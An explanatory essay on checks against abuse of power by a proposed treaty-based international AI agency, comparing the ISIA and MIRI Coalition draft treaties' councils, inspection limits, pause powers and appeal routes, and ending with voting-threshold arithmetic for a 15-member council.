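# Institutional checks against abuse by an international AI agency

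## What an international AI agency could do, and how it could abuse its powers

An international AI agency is a proposed organisation, created by treaty, that would supervise the development of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. In most versions, its staff would inspect data centres, its governing bodies would permit or forbid the training of large models, and it would call on states to punish violations. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. No such AI agency exists, but there are full treaty texts, including a 2025 draft that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and would create an International Superintelligence Agency (the ISIA draft), and a November 2025 draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the Coalition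 draft).

A body strong enough to stop a superpower's leading company from training a model could also turn that strength to bad ends. Hence the interest in checks, meaning any rule or body that restrains the agency itself. ("Safeguards" would be the natural word, but in this field it already refers to the IAEA's nuclear inspections.)

### The parts of an international organisation

Most international organisations have the same basic structure. A treaty, sometimes called a charter or statute, creates the organisation and lists its powers. An assembly of all member states meets, typically once a year, to settle the budget and broad direction. A smaller council of states takes the main decisions between those meetings; in the IAEA, this is the 35-member Board of Governors. A secretariat of permanent international staff, led by a director-general, does the daily work, such as inspections, laboratory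 analysis and reports.

Council members in these bodies are diplomats who take instructions from their governments, while secretariat staff are supposed to take none. Some secretariats also have standing of their own. Columbia SIPA's *On the Agency and Pathology of International Organizations* points out that Article 7 of the United Nations (UN) Charter makes the UN Secretariat a principal organ beside the General Assembly and the Security Council, and that Article 99 gives its head a political role.

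Important decisions often pass through several of these parts. The General Assembly appoints the UN's secretary-general, but only on the Security Council's recommendation, so neither body can install a leader alone. Before that, member states nominate the candidates, who submit a vision statement and disclose how they finance their campaigns, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*.

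"Abuse by the agency" can therefore mean different things. A director-general might go further than the council allowed. A majority on the council might use an obedient secretariat against the minority. Or a single government might get its way through a few well-placed officials, while everyone else at the agency acts properly.

### The powers in the proposals

The agency's central power is over training runs, the computations that produce or modify an AI model. Regulators often measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Under a licensing system, a developer must apply to the agency before starting a run above some threshold, and the agency can approve it, attach conditions or refuse. A power to pause lets the agency suspend such a run after it has started.

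Neither power is much use unless someone can check compliance, so the proposals add inspections of data centres. In some cases these include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another state's request. Inspectors who do this properly will learn where the chips are, how a company trains its models and how it protects them, so the agency will hold some of the most valuable secrets in the industry.

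Developers also learn to get the same capability from less computation, so a fixed FLOP limit gradually becomes less effective. That is a good reason to let the agency change its own thresholds. Though it looks technical, this power is probably the agency's broadest, because setting the threshold determines who is subject to its other powers.

The last step is punishment, and an international agency normally has no police or army to enforce it. The agency can find that a state has broken the rules and call for sanctions, but its members or the UN Security Council have to act.

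### Five kinds of abuse

Abuse here means using the agency's powers outside its mandate, for a private or national end, selectively, or without the procedure it owes to those affected. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) takes a broader view, in which accountability exposes both the unauthorised exercise of power and decisions that those entitled to judge consider unwise or unjust. Under the narrower definition used here, a lawful pause that turns out to be foolish is a mistake but not an abuse.

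When an agency exceeds its mandate, it will often do so through a defensible reading of the treaty. Suppose the treaty covers training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and a hospital uses 10^20 FLOP to adapt a freely available model to read X-rays. If the agency decides to count the computation used to train the original model, the total exceeds the threshold and the hospital needs a licence. The agency might have a decent argument for this, since without some such rule a developer could avoid the threshold by splitting one large run into many small ones.

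Selective enforcement means applying a sound rule to some and sparing others. For example, if two companies each fail to report a large training run, the agency might send a letter to the one whose government sits on its council and cut off the other's access to its chips. Each decision might be defensible on its own, so reviewers would have to compare the two cases to detect the abuse.

Leaking or exploiting secrets is a worse danger for AI than the nuclear precedent suggests. Inspectors who learn how an enrichment plant works would still have to build one to use that knowledge, but those who copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, have the model itself and can give it to an intelligence service or a competitor in their own country.

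Emergency powers are easy to prolong. Suppose that after a serious incident the director-general suspends all large training runs for 30 days, then extends the order in each of the next two months on the grounds that the danger has not passed. Each time she relies on evidence too sensitive to publish, so nobody outside the agency can show that the danger is over.

Finally, the agency could harm firms or people who have no way to complain. For example, inspectors might misread a data centre's power records and the agency might report a secret training run, so that the operator loses its licence and its customers. The operator has no seat in the organisation, because only states do. It cannot easily sue in a national court either, because most international organisations are legally immune from such suits. If its own government does not want to quarrel with the agency, the complaint goes no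 further. This case seems the most likely to go unnoticed, because in the other four some government usually has a reason to object.

### Harm without bad intent

The abuses described so far assume that someone has improper aims. *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (Barnett and Finnemore, 1999) describes a less visible way for an organisation to go wrong. It argues that international organisations gain authority from impersonal rules and specialised expertise, which make any bureaucracy useful, and that these same features can lead an organisation to defeat its own stated purpose. The paper calls such behaviour pathological when it comes from the organisation's internal culture, and names five mechanisms that produce it.

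An agency can come to treat its rules as ends rather than means. The UN came to treat elections as the sign of a successful mission and held them even where its own officials thought them premature. Barnett and Finnemore write that in Bosnia the vote ratified the ethnic separation that outside powers had intervened to prevent. An AI agency could do something similar with computation, measured in FLOP. Computation is easy to count, and an agency with good procedures for counting it might keep doing so even after the danger came from systems that need little of it.

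Universal rules also fail to account for local differences. In the Asian financial crises of the 1990s, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) prescribed budget cuts and high interest rates, much as it had in Latin America, even though the Asian governments had not been overspending. The IMF later admitted that this made matters worse.

The case closest to abuse is that of the UN's refugee agency, which before 1980 insisted that refugees return home only if the return was safe and voluntary. The agency then made small exceptions, each with its reasons, until involuntary returns became more frequent and staff weighed the principle against other goals such as peace-building. Barnett and Finnemore call this the normalisation of deviance. An AI agency's rule that inspectors never copy model weights could easily erode in the same way.

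Their fourth mechanism is insulation from feedback, and an AI agency seems very vulnerable to it. They expect insulation to cause problems where staff share the same professional training and where success is hard to measure. An agency full of AI safety specialists trying to prevent a catastrophe would meet both conditions. The fifth mechanism is conflict between departments with different outlooks. At the refugee agency, lawyers defended refugees' rights, while regional bureaus were more willing to accept risky returns that suited member states.

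Barnett and Finnemore give illustrations but don't count how often international organisations go wrong, and they call the link between bureaucratic culture and failure probabilistic. They knew of no study of the normalisation of deviance in an international organisation and supplied the refugee case themselves. They also report a rival explanation from Keohane, that international organisations often follow bad policies because they are weak and states leave them no better option. Where Keohane is right, a check on the secretariat would not address the problem, because the states are responsible for it.

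### To whom the agency would answer

Grant and Keohane respond to the common complaint that international organisations are unaccountable by distinguishing two meanings of accountability. Under delegation, power-holders answer to those who gave them the power, while under participation they answer to those affected by their decisions. The World Bank answers to the states on its executive board and much less to the villagers displaced by a dam it funds, so officials who call it accountable and critics who disagree can both be right.

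Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms of accountability. The right-hand column below applies them to a hypothetical AI agency.

| Mechanism | Who can impose a cost | Possible form in an AI agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors within the organisation | The director-general dismisses an inspector who copied files |
| Supervisory | Member states and their institutions | The council narrows the director-general's authority |
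| Fiscal | Those who pay | A large contributor withholds its dues |
| Legal | Courts and similar bodies | A tribunal annuls the refusal of a licence |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Very little, as the agency would sell nothing |
| Peer | Comparable organisations | National AI institutes stop sharing test results |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Governments and firms cooperate less willingly |

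Taking a broad view of accountability, Grant and Keohane find that multilateral organisations are highly constrained, in many respects more so than powerful states. But these organisations are accountable mainly to powerful states. An AI agency could therefore answer to its supervisors and funders and still treat a small country's companies badly, because the governments able to stop it did not object.

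They also argue that national regulators in informal networks restrain one another only if their interests differ, and that otherwise they are more likely to collude against outsiders. The same worry applies to any agency with a very small council, including the one in the Coalition draft, whose council starts with the United States and China. Those two countries have many conflicting interests, but they share an interest in nobody else catching up.

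### Abuse and paralysis

Checks against abuse can cause the opposite error, paralysis, in which they stop the agency from taking a justified action. Most checks that make abuse less likely make paralysis more likely.

If the director-general can order a halt to a training run alone, she could do so to please her home government. A rule requiring two-thirds of the council to agree would block such an order, but it would also block a justified order against a company whose government has enough friends on the council. The vote count would not show whether the objectors had found a flaw in the evidence or were protecting the company.

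The veto in the UN Security Council lets a permanent member keep out a secretary-general it considers hostile, but it could also leave the UN without one. On December 4, 2026, with António Guterres due to leave office at the end of the month, ABC News reported that the Council could not agree on a successor (*UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth informal poll with eleven votes in favour and four against, according to the Greek news site Enikos (*ΟΗΕ*, 2026). A recommendation needs nine votes, but any of the five permanent members can block it. The Charter has no rule for what happens if the Council never agrees (Massoud, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*, 2026). An AI agency would have less time to resolve such a deadlock, because a training run may finish before its council agrees.

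Some checks avoid this trade-off. A second laboratory that repeats a measurement can catch both a false accusation and a false acquittal, because its result depends on the facts of the case. Such checks are worth looking for, even though they take time and spread secrets to more people.

The trade-off also depends on what happens when the agency does nothing. If training is allowed unless the agency forbids it, a voting rule that often deadlocks the council protects developers but lets dangerous runs go ahead. If training requires a licence, the same rule can shut developers down, because a deadlocked council cannot license even harmless projects.

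People disagree about how much paralysis to accept in the agency partly because they disagree about AI, not just about institutions. Someone who believes that a single unlicensed training run could cause human extinction will tolerate a fair amount of abuse if that helps the agency catch such a run. People who consider this a remote possibility see little benefit to justify giving an agency worldwide authority over a general-purpose technology.

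### Checks before, during and after a decision

Grant and Keohane distinguish checks and balances, which prevent improper decisions by requiring several institutions to cooperate in making them, from accountability, which always comes afterwards. They add that fear of a later penalty can deter abuse beforehand. For an agency with inspectors and emergency powers, it helps to add a third category, checks that apply while the agency is using its powers.

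Voting thresholds, vetoes and technical locks that open only with several states' consent constrain the agency before it makes a decision. Expiry dates on emergency orders, and a rule that inspectors hand their findings to someone else to judge, constrain it while it carries out a decision. Afterwards, courts and audits can review what it did, and states can remove the director-general or withhold funds.

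Different kinds of abuse need checks at different times. Protection against the theft of model weights has to come beforehand, because no court can recall copied weights. To keep emergency powers from being prolonged, a limit has to apply while they are in force. A company that wrongly lost its licence can get it back afterwards, perhaps with compensation, but it may never make up for six months out of such a fast-moving field.

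### The situation in late 2026

The idea of an AI counterpart to the IAEA gained prominence in spring 2023, when OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed one for work on superintelligence. Guterres soon supported the idea. Within a year, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, judged that the search for a single institution had faded and expected a patchwork of overlapping bodies.

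As of early December 2026, no international body can inspect a data centre or stop a training run. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) describe the two main UN bodies on AI: the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which released a preliminary report at that meeting. The role of these bodies is limited to discussion and assessment.

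Calls for something stronger multiplied in September. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the chemical weapons inspectorate, urged governments to treat AI like nuclear and disease risks in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). A candidate for UN secretary-general wanted AI regulated like nuclear weapons, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter controls, describes the General Assembly's opening week. That week, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, and the heads of three AI companies asked the Security Council for common testing standards. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

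The United States and China, the two states that matter most, are holding limited talks on AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported a first bilateral AI dialogue in September, even as Trump dismissed guardrails in public. The Washington summit that followed produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). But in parallel statements, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

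Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen in November, President Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but the agreement he described did not include an inspectorate.

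## Safeguards against abuse in the published draft treaties and blueprints

The ISIA draft and the Coalition draft are among the most detailed designs for an AI agency. The ISIA draft is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*. The Coalition draft, from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), shares much of its wording but has different governing bodies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Comparing the two drafts shows fairly directly how a different council affects the same powers.

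Both drafts ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require states to report runs above 10^22 FLOP before they begin. Owners must keep chip clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors in monitored facilities. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab, so the agency would supervise many organisations with little political influence as well as the large AI companies.

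The ISIA draft states that its writers are not policymakers or experts in international law, and both texts leave a lot of detail to unwritten annexes. Some of the missing checks may therefore be unfinished work rather than deliberate omissions.

### Two kinds of council

Under the ISIA draft, the agency has the usual conference, council and secretariat. The conference, in which every member state has one vote, sets policy, adopts the budget and elects ten of the council's 15 members for two-year terms. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other seats. A director-general leads the secretariat for a four-year term, renewable once.

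The council needs two-thirds of the votes to appoint or recall the director-general, or to exempt a project (in medical technology, for example) from the training limits, but only a majority to approve a challenge inspection. The permanent members have no veto, so a majority could send inspectors to the United States or China over that country's objection.

The Coalition draft has no assembly. Its council starts with two members, the United States and China. Both must agree on every "proactive" decision, and either can veto any decision by the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's secretariat. The council can invite other states to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they have no vote. It can also add members, though MIRI describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" just those two countries.

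Scher and colleagues argue that power over the agreement should reflect geopolitical realities, since no agreement can work without both countries, and that a small council can adapt the rules faster. They cite nuclear arms treaties under which Washington and Moscow each verified the other's compliance. They also liken their council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which is a weaker comparison because the Board is much larger.

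The United States and China gain the most from the change. No majority can turn the agency against either of them, and it is hard to imagine either government ratifying a treaty without that protection. The many countries that fear domination by one superpower also gain something from the other's veto. While the two disagree, each will sometimes block an abuse against a third state for its own reasons.

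Under the Coalition draft, states other than the United States and China lose the guaranteed votes they would have under the ISIA draft. South Korea, which makes much of the memory in AI chips, could win a council seat under the ISIA draft and would in any case vote on the budget in the Conference. Under the Coalition draft, it would have no vote unless the United States and China both agreed to add it to the council. They might, since Scher and colleagues expect that the council may admit states with specific leverage over AI development. Until then, South Korea would also lack a contributor's leverage, because only council members pay for the regular budget.

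The two-member council also makes paralysis more likely in the countries with the most advanced AI. A challenge inspection in China would need China's consent, because the Coalition draft has no rule that excludes an interested member from a decision. Scher and colleagues compensate by having both powers run their own verification, using their intelligence services and everything the technical body collects. The two powers would therefore rely heavily on national intelligence to check each other, and challenge inspections would matter mainly in other countries, which cannot refuse them.

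The difference is greatest where force is involved. Both drafts allow states to take "protective actions" against a project aimed at superintelligence, including sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Both also presume that unauthorised training beyond the limits has that aim. The council then reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate. Under the ISIA draft, a majority could condemn a strike by a permanent member, whereas under the Coalition draft, the council could condemn a strike by the United States or China only if that country agreed.

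### Limits on inspections

Both drafts have nearly the same rules for challenge inspections. A state can request an inspection, or the agency's own analysts can prompt one, if there is credible information about dangerous AI activities. Once the council approves, the inspected state has 24 hours to give access. Both the inspected state and the requesting state must accept the inspectors, and no state has to allow more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

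The right to reject inspectors protects a country against spies and inspectors chosen for their hostility. It also gives a guilty state a way to stall, since neither draft has a rule for what happens if a state rejects every inspector. The agency is supposed to keep lists of inspectors whom states have accepted in advance, which would help if states approve enough names.

During the 24-hour wait, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. This makes it hard to remove chips, which are bulky, but does much less to stop an operator from deleting files. Neither text gives employees and visitors affected by the searches a way to complain.

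The annual cap on inspections offers less protection than it appears to. In the ISIA draft, a council majority can both approve inspections and change the cap, so a majority that wanted to harass a country could raise the cap first. In the Coalition draft, changing the cap takes consensus, so the United States and China can each hold it at 20. Neither has much need for the cap, because each can refuse any inspection. Other countries can rely on it only while the United States or China opposes raising it.

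The cap also doesn't cover continuous monitoring of declared data centres, which is probably how inspectors would learn most of the secrets they come across. That monitoring can include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and rerunning a company's workloads to check whether it described them honestly.

Both drafts restrict what inspectors may do with this knowledge. Agency staff get supervised access to training data, with a log of what they look at, and challenge inspectors may tell the council only what is relevant to the treaty. The Coalition draft also bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training facility, which is probably the most useful confidentiality rule in either draft because a guard at the door can enforce it.

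However, the Coalition draft obliges the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, without filtering. The technical body can demand copies of a model during training, including the finished version. A separate article bars states from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees, and the draft does not specify which rule prevails. If the duty to share information prevails, a South Korean company that submits to monitoring could end up handing its model to the governments of its two strongest competitors.

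The ISIA draft has a stricter rule. The agency must keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation, in which case it must give all member states enough information to judge for themselves. This helps prevent leaks. It also helps prevent selective enforcement, because states can compare the evidence with what the agency did in other cases.

Both drafts let the director-general release detailed information from model tests to states or the public if she thinks it may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. She doesn't need the council's prior approval, and a later veto could not make the information secret again. Neither draft sets a penalty for inspectors who leak information, although Scher and colleagues note that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for doing so.

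### Changing the rules

A treaty can also restrain an agency by making its powers hard to extend. Under the ISIA draft, any state may propose an amendment, but a third of the members must support considering it and all members must accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, a state that stays silent for 90 days is treated as accepting it. Every state can therefore block a change to the main text, including the voting procedures.

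This protection is limited because many important rules can change without an amendment. The secretariat can change the FLOP thresholds, the definition of restricted research and the methods of verification if a majority of the council agrees. For example, it could lower the reporting threshold from 10^22 to 10^19 FLOP, and the hospital from the previous section that adapts a model to read X-rays would then have to report. The hospital's government could vote against the change only if it had a seat on the council.

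Under the Coalition draft, the council can amend the entire agreement by itself. It must send its proposals to the other members with an explanation, and they may recommend their own amendments, but the council can ignore them. A state could therefore become bound by obligations it didn't accept when it joined. It could leave, but both drafts require a departing state to give up its large chip clusters or disable them.

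Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule because it makes the limits hard to relax under short-term pressure. That seems right, but a third state has more reason to fear that the two powers will tighten the rules for others or exempt themselves. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that overzealous actors could impose misguided restrictions for little benefit, and they call for careful review. Under their draft, however, the same two governments that can impose the restrictions also review them.

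Both texts provide for a review conference every three years, open to all member states, to assess whether the agreement is achieving its purposes. The conference has no express power to overturn a decision or remove an official, so it acts as a check by making the agency's leaders face criticism from states outside the council. Three years is a long wait for anyone with a grievance, and Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may need to be shorter.

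### A paused training run

Suppose a South Korean company trains a model for medical research with 5×10^23 FLOP, half the level at which both drafts ban training. This takes about five weeks on 160 H100 chips at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. In the third week, tests suggest that the half-trained model is surprisingly good at finding flaws in software. The agency orders a pause, and South Korea has no seat on the council.

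The two drafts differ before the run begins. Under the ISIA draft, South Korea reports the planned run, and the company may proceed if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend that period any number of times. Under the Coalition draft, one American and one Chinese inspector must be at the facility and approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes, with no deadline and no obligation to give reasons. A deadlock would therefore let the run proceed under the ISIA draft but stop it under the Coalition draft.

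Both drafts grant almost the same power to order the pause. Article IV of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft lets the agency pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The ISIA draft doesn't specify which part of the agency gives the order. It would probably be the secretariat under the director-general, since its staff do the monitoring. The Coalition draft gives the power to the technical body. Neither draft requires the council to vote first or defines "worrisome".

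The pause has no expiry date and lasts until the agency considers the run safe. The agency has no duty to re-examine the evidence or publish its reasons. By contrast, when the director-general changes a FLOP threshold in an emergency, both drafts end the change after 30 days unless the council approves it. Pausing a whole class of runs can have much the same effect as lowering a threshold, so a director-general who expected to lose a council vote could use the pause power instead.

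Under the ISIA draft, the agency itself lifts the pause. The council oversees the secretariat and decides most matters by majority, so it could presumably order the director-general to lift the pause, although no clause explicitly gives it that power. Under the Coalition draft, either the United States or China can veto the technical body's decision. If the company were American, the US government could end the pause the same day, even if the warning about the model were correct. The South Korean company would need its government to persuade one of the two powers, which might want something in return.

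The two powers' veto covers only decisions of the technical body, however. The inspectors who approve a run at the start represent their governments, so if the Chinese inspector refused to approve an American run, the United States would have nothing to veto. It could retaliate by refusing Chinese runs.

South Korea would have little chance of a formal appeal under either draft. Any state may raise concerns about how the agreement is working, but the procedure that follows is for complaints against another state. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, after which the council can help settle the matter. The agency is not a party to the treaty, so nobody has a duty to answer a complaint against it. The ISIA draft lets a state appeal to the director-general or the council against excessive delays in reviewing a proposed run, but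 not against a pause in a run that has already started.

MIRI describes the council in the Coalition draft as a possible neutral arbitrator. The council could be neutral in a dispute between, say, Brazil and India, but if South Korea complained that the United States was using the agency to hold back a rival of American companies, the United States could block the ruling.

The company cannot itself appeal under either draft. Researchers have one limited recourse, which is to ask the agency's research division to clarify or change the boundaries of restricted research. But the division decides on these requests itself, and they concern categories of research rather than orders against a particular project. The whistleblower clauses protect people who report violations of the treaty, not people who contest a decision.

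Neither the ISIA draft nor the Coalition draft gives its agency a court or an ombudsperson, an independent official who investigates complaints. The ISIA draft lists the agency's organs as the Conference, the council and the secretariat, while the Coalition draft lists only the council and the technical body. No other article in either text creates a body to review the agency's decisions. Each agency has a legal and compliance division, but it works under the director-general, who can disband divisions.

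Scher and colleagues based their dispute procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention. They note that the convention encourages states to refer suitable cases to the International Court of Justice, but their draft omits this provision. They want rulings within hours or days, so that states wait for them before taking protective actions, and a court could seldom work that fast. A court could still review an order to pause after it was issued, while the order stayed in force.

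### The charge of authoritarianism

Scher and colleagues partly accept the objection that their plan would enable authoritarianism. They write that governments could misuse the centralised AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They mainly reply that the present course is more dangerous. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys the company, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. They add that a halt would leave time to build better institutions first.

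This reply assumes that someone could become a dictator by controlling an obedient superintelligence, which MIRI considers unlikely. MIRI believes that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence pursue its developers' intended goals, and that building one with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. If so, dictatorship is a small part of the danger, and the case for accepting the plan's authoritarian risks depends on the risk of extinction. People who expect superintelligence to be easier to control have more reason to fear dictatorship, but they might prefer public oversight of the leading companies to a worldwide halt.

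Scher and colleagues also compare their plan with having no agreement at all. Even if they are right that the plan is less dangerous, that doesn't show it needs so few checks. A tribunal could hear the South Korean company's complaint without bringing superintelligence any closer, as long as the training stayed paused in the meantime.

Scher and colleagues add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports of sensitive technology and restricts the publication of nuclear research. These examples show that such powers are not new, but not that governments have used them well. Scher and colleagues warn elsewhere that a precedent shows a measure is feasible, not that it is effective. Americans can also challenge some of their government's measures in court, but the draft provides no way for them to challenge the technical body's measures there.

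Finally, they suggest that multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency would reduce the risk of misuse. Their Coalition draft does best on narrow powers, where it improves on the ISIA draft for researchers. The ISIA draft would allow the agency to monitor certain researchers' whereabouts and employment, while the Coalition draft mentions only employment. The Coalition draft also lets a researcher's home state supervise interviews by American and Chinese officials. The ISIA draft restricts all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning, while the Coalition draft restricts only work that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification.

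Transparency is more limited. A state that takes protective action must publicly explain the purpose and targets of the action and the conditions under which it will stop. But the technical body need not publish a pause order, and the details of its model tests stay secret by default. Multilateral control initially involves only two governments, and one of them is a one-party state.

The most serious risk to individuals may come from their own governments. Both drafts require every member to set up or empower a national agency to penalise banned research. A government could accuse a computer scientist it considers troublesome of doing such research and cite the treaty as its reason. Both drafts require proportionate penalties, but neither guarantees the accused a fair hearing. The asylum they promise whistleblowers would help only people who had reported a violation or another serious danger.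 Scher and colleagues make a reasonable case that a halt could prevent a worse concentration of power, but they leave most of the protection against this kind of abuse to national law.

### Other blueprints

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a treaty that would postpone creating an agency. States would ban training above 10^24 FLOP themselves, meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, and negotiate in good faith to create an enforcement body. They would settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, which could include a court, but none would be obliged to appear before one.

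Postponing the agency also postpones deciding how to check it, and the few powers Miotti gives it are troubling in combination. The agency would enforce the ban, adjust the thresholds and conduct its own research on highly powerful AI. It could also lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. It would therefore judge the safety of its own project, and the text provides for no outside reviewer.

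The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, proposed by a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, spreads these functions more widely. It suggests that a council could take political decisions, a commission give scientific advice, an agency monitor compliance, a joint laboratory conduct research and an adjudication mechanism settle disputes. Its rules could also vary with the danger, from no international regulation of low-risk AI to a ban on the most extreme kinds, in which case the agency would not deal with most AI developers. But these are options for a later protocol, and how much they would protect against abuse depends on details such as who could bring a case.

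*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, pairs an international commission with a tribunal. It also relies heavily on national regulators, which could shut down training runs, revoke licences and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies. The plan calls for these regulators to be adequately independent of politics. That would be difficult in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party, so a main check in the plan would be weakest in one of the two countries that matter most.

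The Conditional AI Safety Treaty gives the power to pause development to a network of AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test advanced models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that the network oversee audits of a developer's models, information security and governance once the developer's training exceeds a compute threshold. The network can order a pause if the risks prove unacceptable. This avoids concentrating power in one director-general, and institutes from rival countries would have reason to question each other's findings. However, their staff are likely to have similar training and may make the same mistakes. Companies would also want to know who decides which risks are unacceptable.

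Some proposals from 2026 start from different models. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, looks to banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when states kept their own supervisors but agreed on shared standards, including extra capital, for banks whose failure would endanger the global system. A similar AI regime could leave enforcement to national authorities and apply only to the most dangerous systems. An international body that only sets standards has few chances to steal secrets or punish a company unfairly. But each government would judge its own companies, which is a poor arrangement if the fear is that governments will cheat.

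The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, proposed a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks in July 2026. According to Founding Fuel's *Why AI needs a new safety architecture*, the proposal starts from the premise that regulators usually learn from failures such as plane crashes, while some AI failures might leave no second chance. This is a strong reason to give an agency its powers early. It is less convincing as a reason to add the checks later if the agency controls most of the world's AI chips, because its leaders would have the means to resist correction. Drafters may still be tempted to wait, on the theory that people can correct an abusive agency but not a catastrophe.

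| Plan | Who decides | Main checks | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIA draft | A council of 15 states, mostly by majority | Agreed inspectors; 20 challenge inspections per country a year; every state can block amendments | The council |
| Coalition draft | The United States and China, by consensus | The same inspection limits; each power can veto the technical body | The council |
| Miotti's treaty | Member states, until they create an agency | Yearly review of thresholds | The states involved, by means they choose |
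| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | Possibly a council | Separate bodies for politics, science and monitoring | Possibly an adjudication mechanism |
| *A Narrow Path* | An international commission and national regulators | Regulators independent of politics | A tribunal |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A network of AI safety institutes | Several institutes share the power; a pause requires unacceptable risk | No separate body in its outline |

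## Supermajority voting and balanced boards

Supermajority rules are probably the simplest check available, since they need no court, auditor or special hardware. The ISIA draft, for example, requires a two-thirds vote to appoint or recall the director-general. Such rules let a minority block a decision, so a higher threshold reduces the risk of approving bad decisions but increases the risk of blocking good ones.

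### The costs of a higher threshold

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the standard account of voting thresholds in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing a voting rule for a group she belongs to. She expects two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm she suffers when other members make decisions against her interests. Decision costs are the time and effort it takes to get enough members to agree.

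External costs fall as the required number of votes rises. A member would expect many decisions that hurt her if any one member could act for the whole group, but none if every member had to agree, because she could block them. Decision costs rise with the number of votes required, most steeply near unanimity. When a proposal needs only some of the members, its sponsor can turn to someone else if one member demands too much. Near unanimity the sponsor has no one else to turn to, so each remaining member can hold out for most of the benefit. Buchanan and Tullock also count paralysis as a decision cost, because they include the agreements that are never reached.

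The best threshold is the number of votes that minimizes the sum of external costs and decision costs. Someone who cared only about external costs would require unanimity. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, points out that someone who cared only about decision costs would choose a dictator.

The best threshold also depends on the decision. Buchanan and Tullock would want something close to unanimity before a group can change established property rights, and less for ordinary public services. By this reasoning, an AI agency should need more votes to take away a company's chips than to inspect its data centre. Under the ISIA draft, by contrast, the council needs a two-thirds vote to exempt a medical project from the training limits, but only a majority to make a state that broke the treaty give up AI hardware. That makes sense if wrongly permitting a project is much worse than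 wrongly stopping one, as the draft assumes.

Buchanan and Tullock's theory fits an AI agency badly in two ways. It assumes that people choose a voting rule without knowing who will outvote whom. But the United States and China already know that they are home to most of the companies the agency would regulate, so they have reason to want a veto for themselves and low voting thresholds for everyone else. The theory also protects only those who have a vote, so even a unanimous council can harm a country that has no seat on it.

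### The arithmetic for a council of 15

Suppose that each of *n* members votes yes with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that a proposal needs *q* votes. The chance that it passes is

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = q to k = n.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*. Each term is the probability of exactly *k* yes votes, and the sum covers every result that reaches the threshold. For a council of 15, the formula gives these figures:

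| Votes needed | Each member votes yes with probability 0.5 | Each member votes yes with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (majority) | 50% | 99.6% |
| 10 (two-thirds) | 15% | 94% |
| 12 (four-fifths) | 1.8% | 65% |

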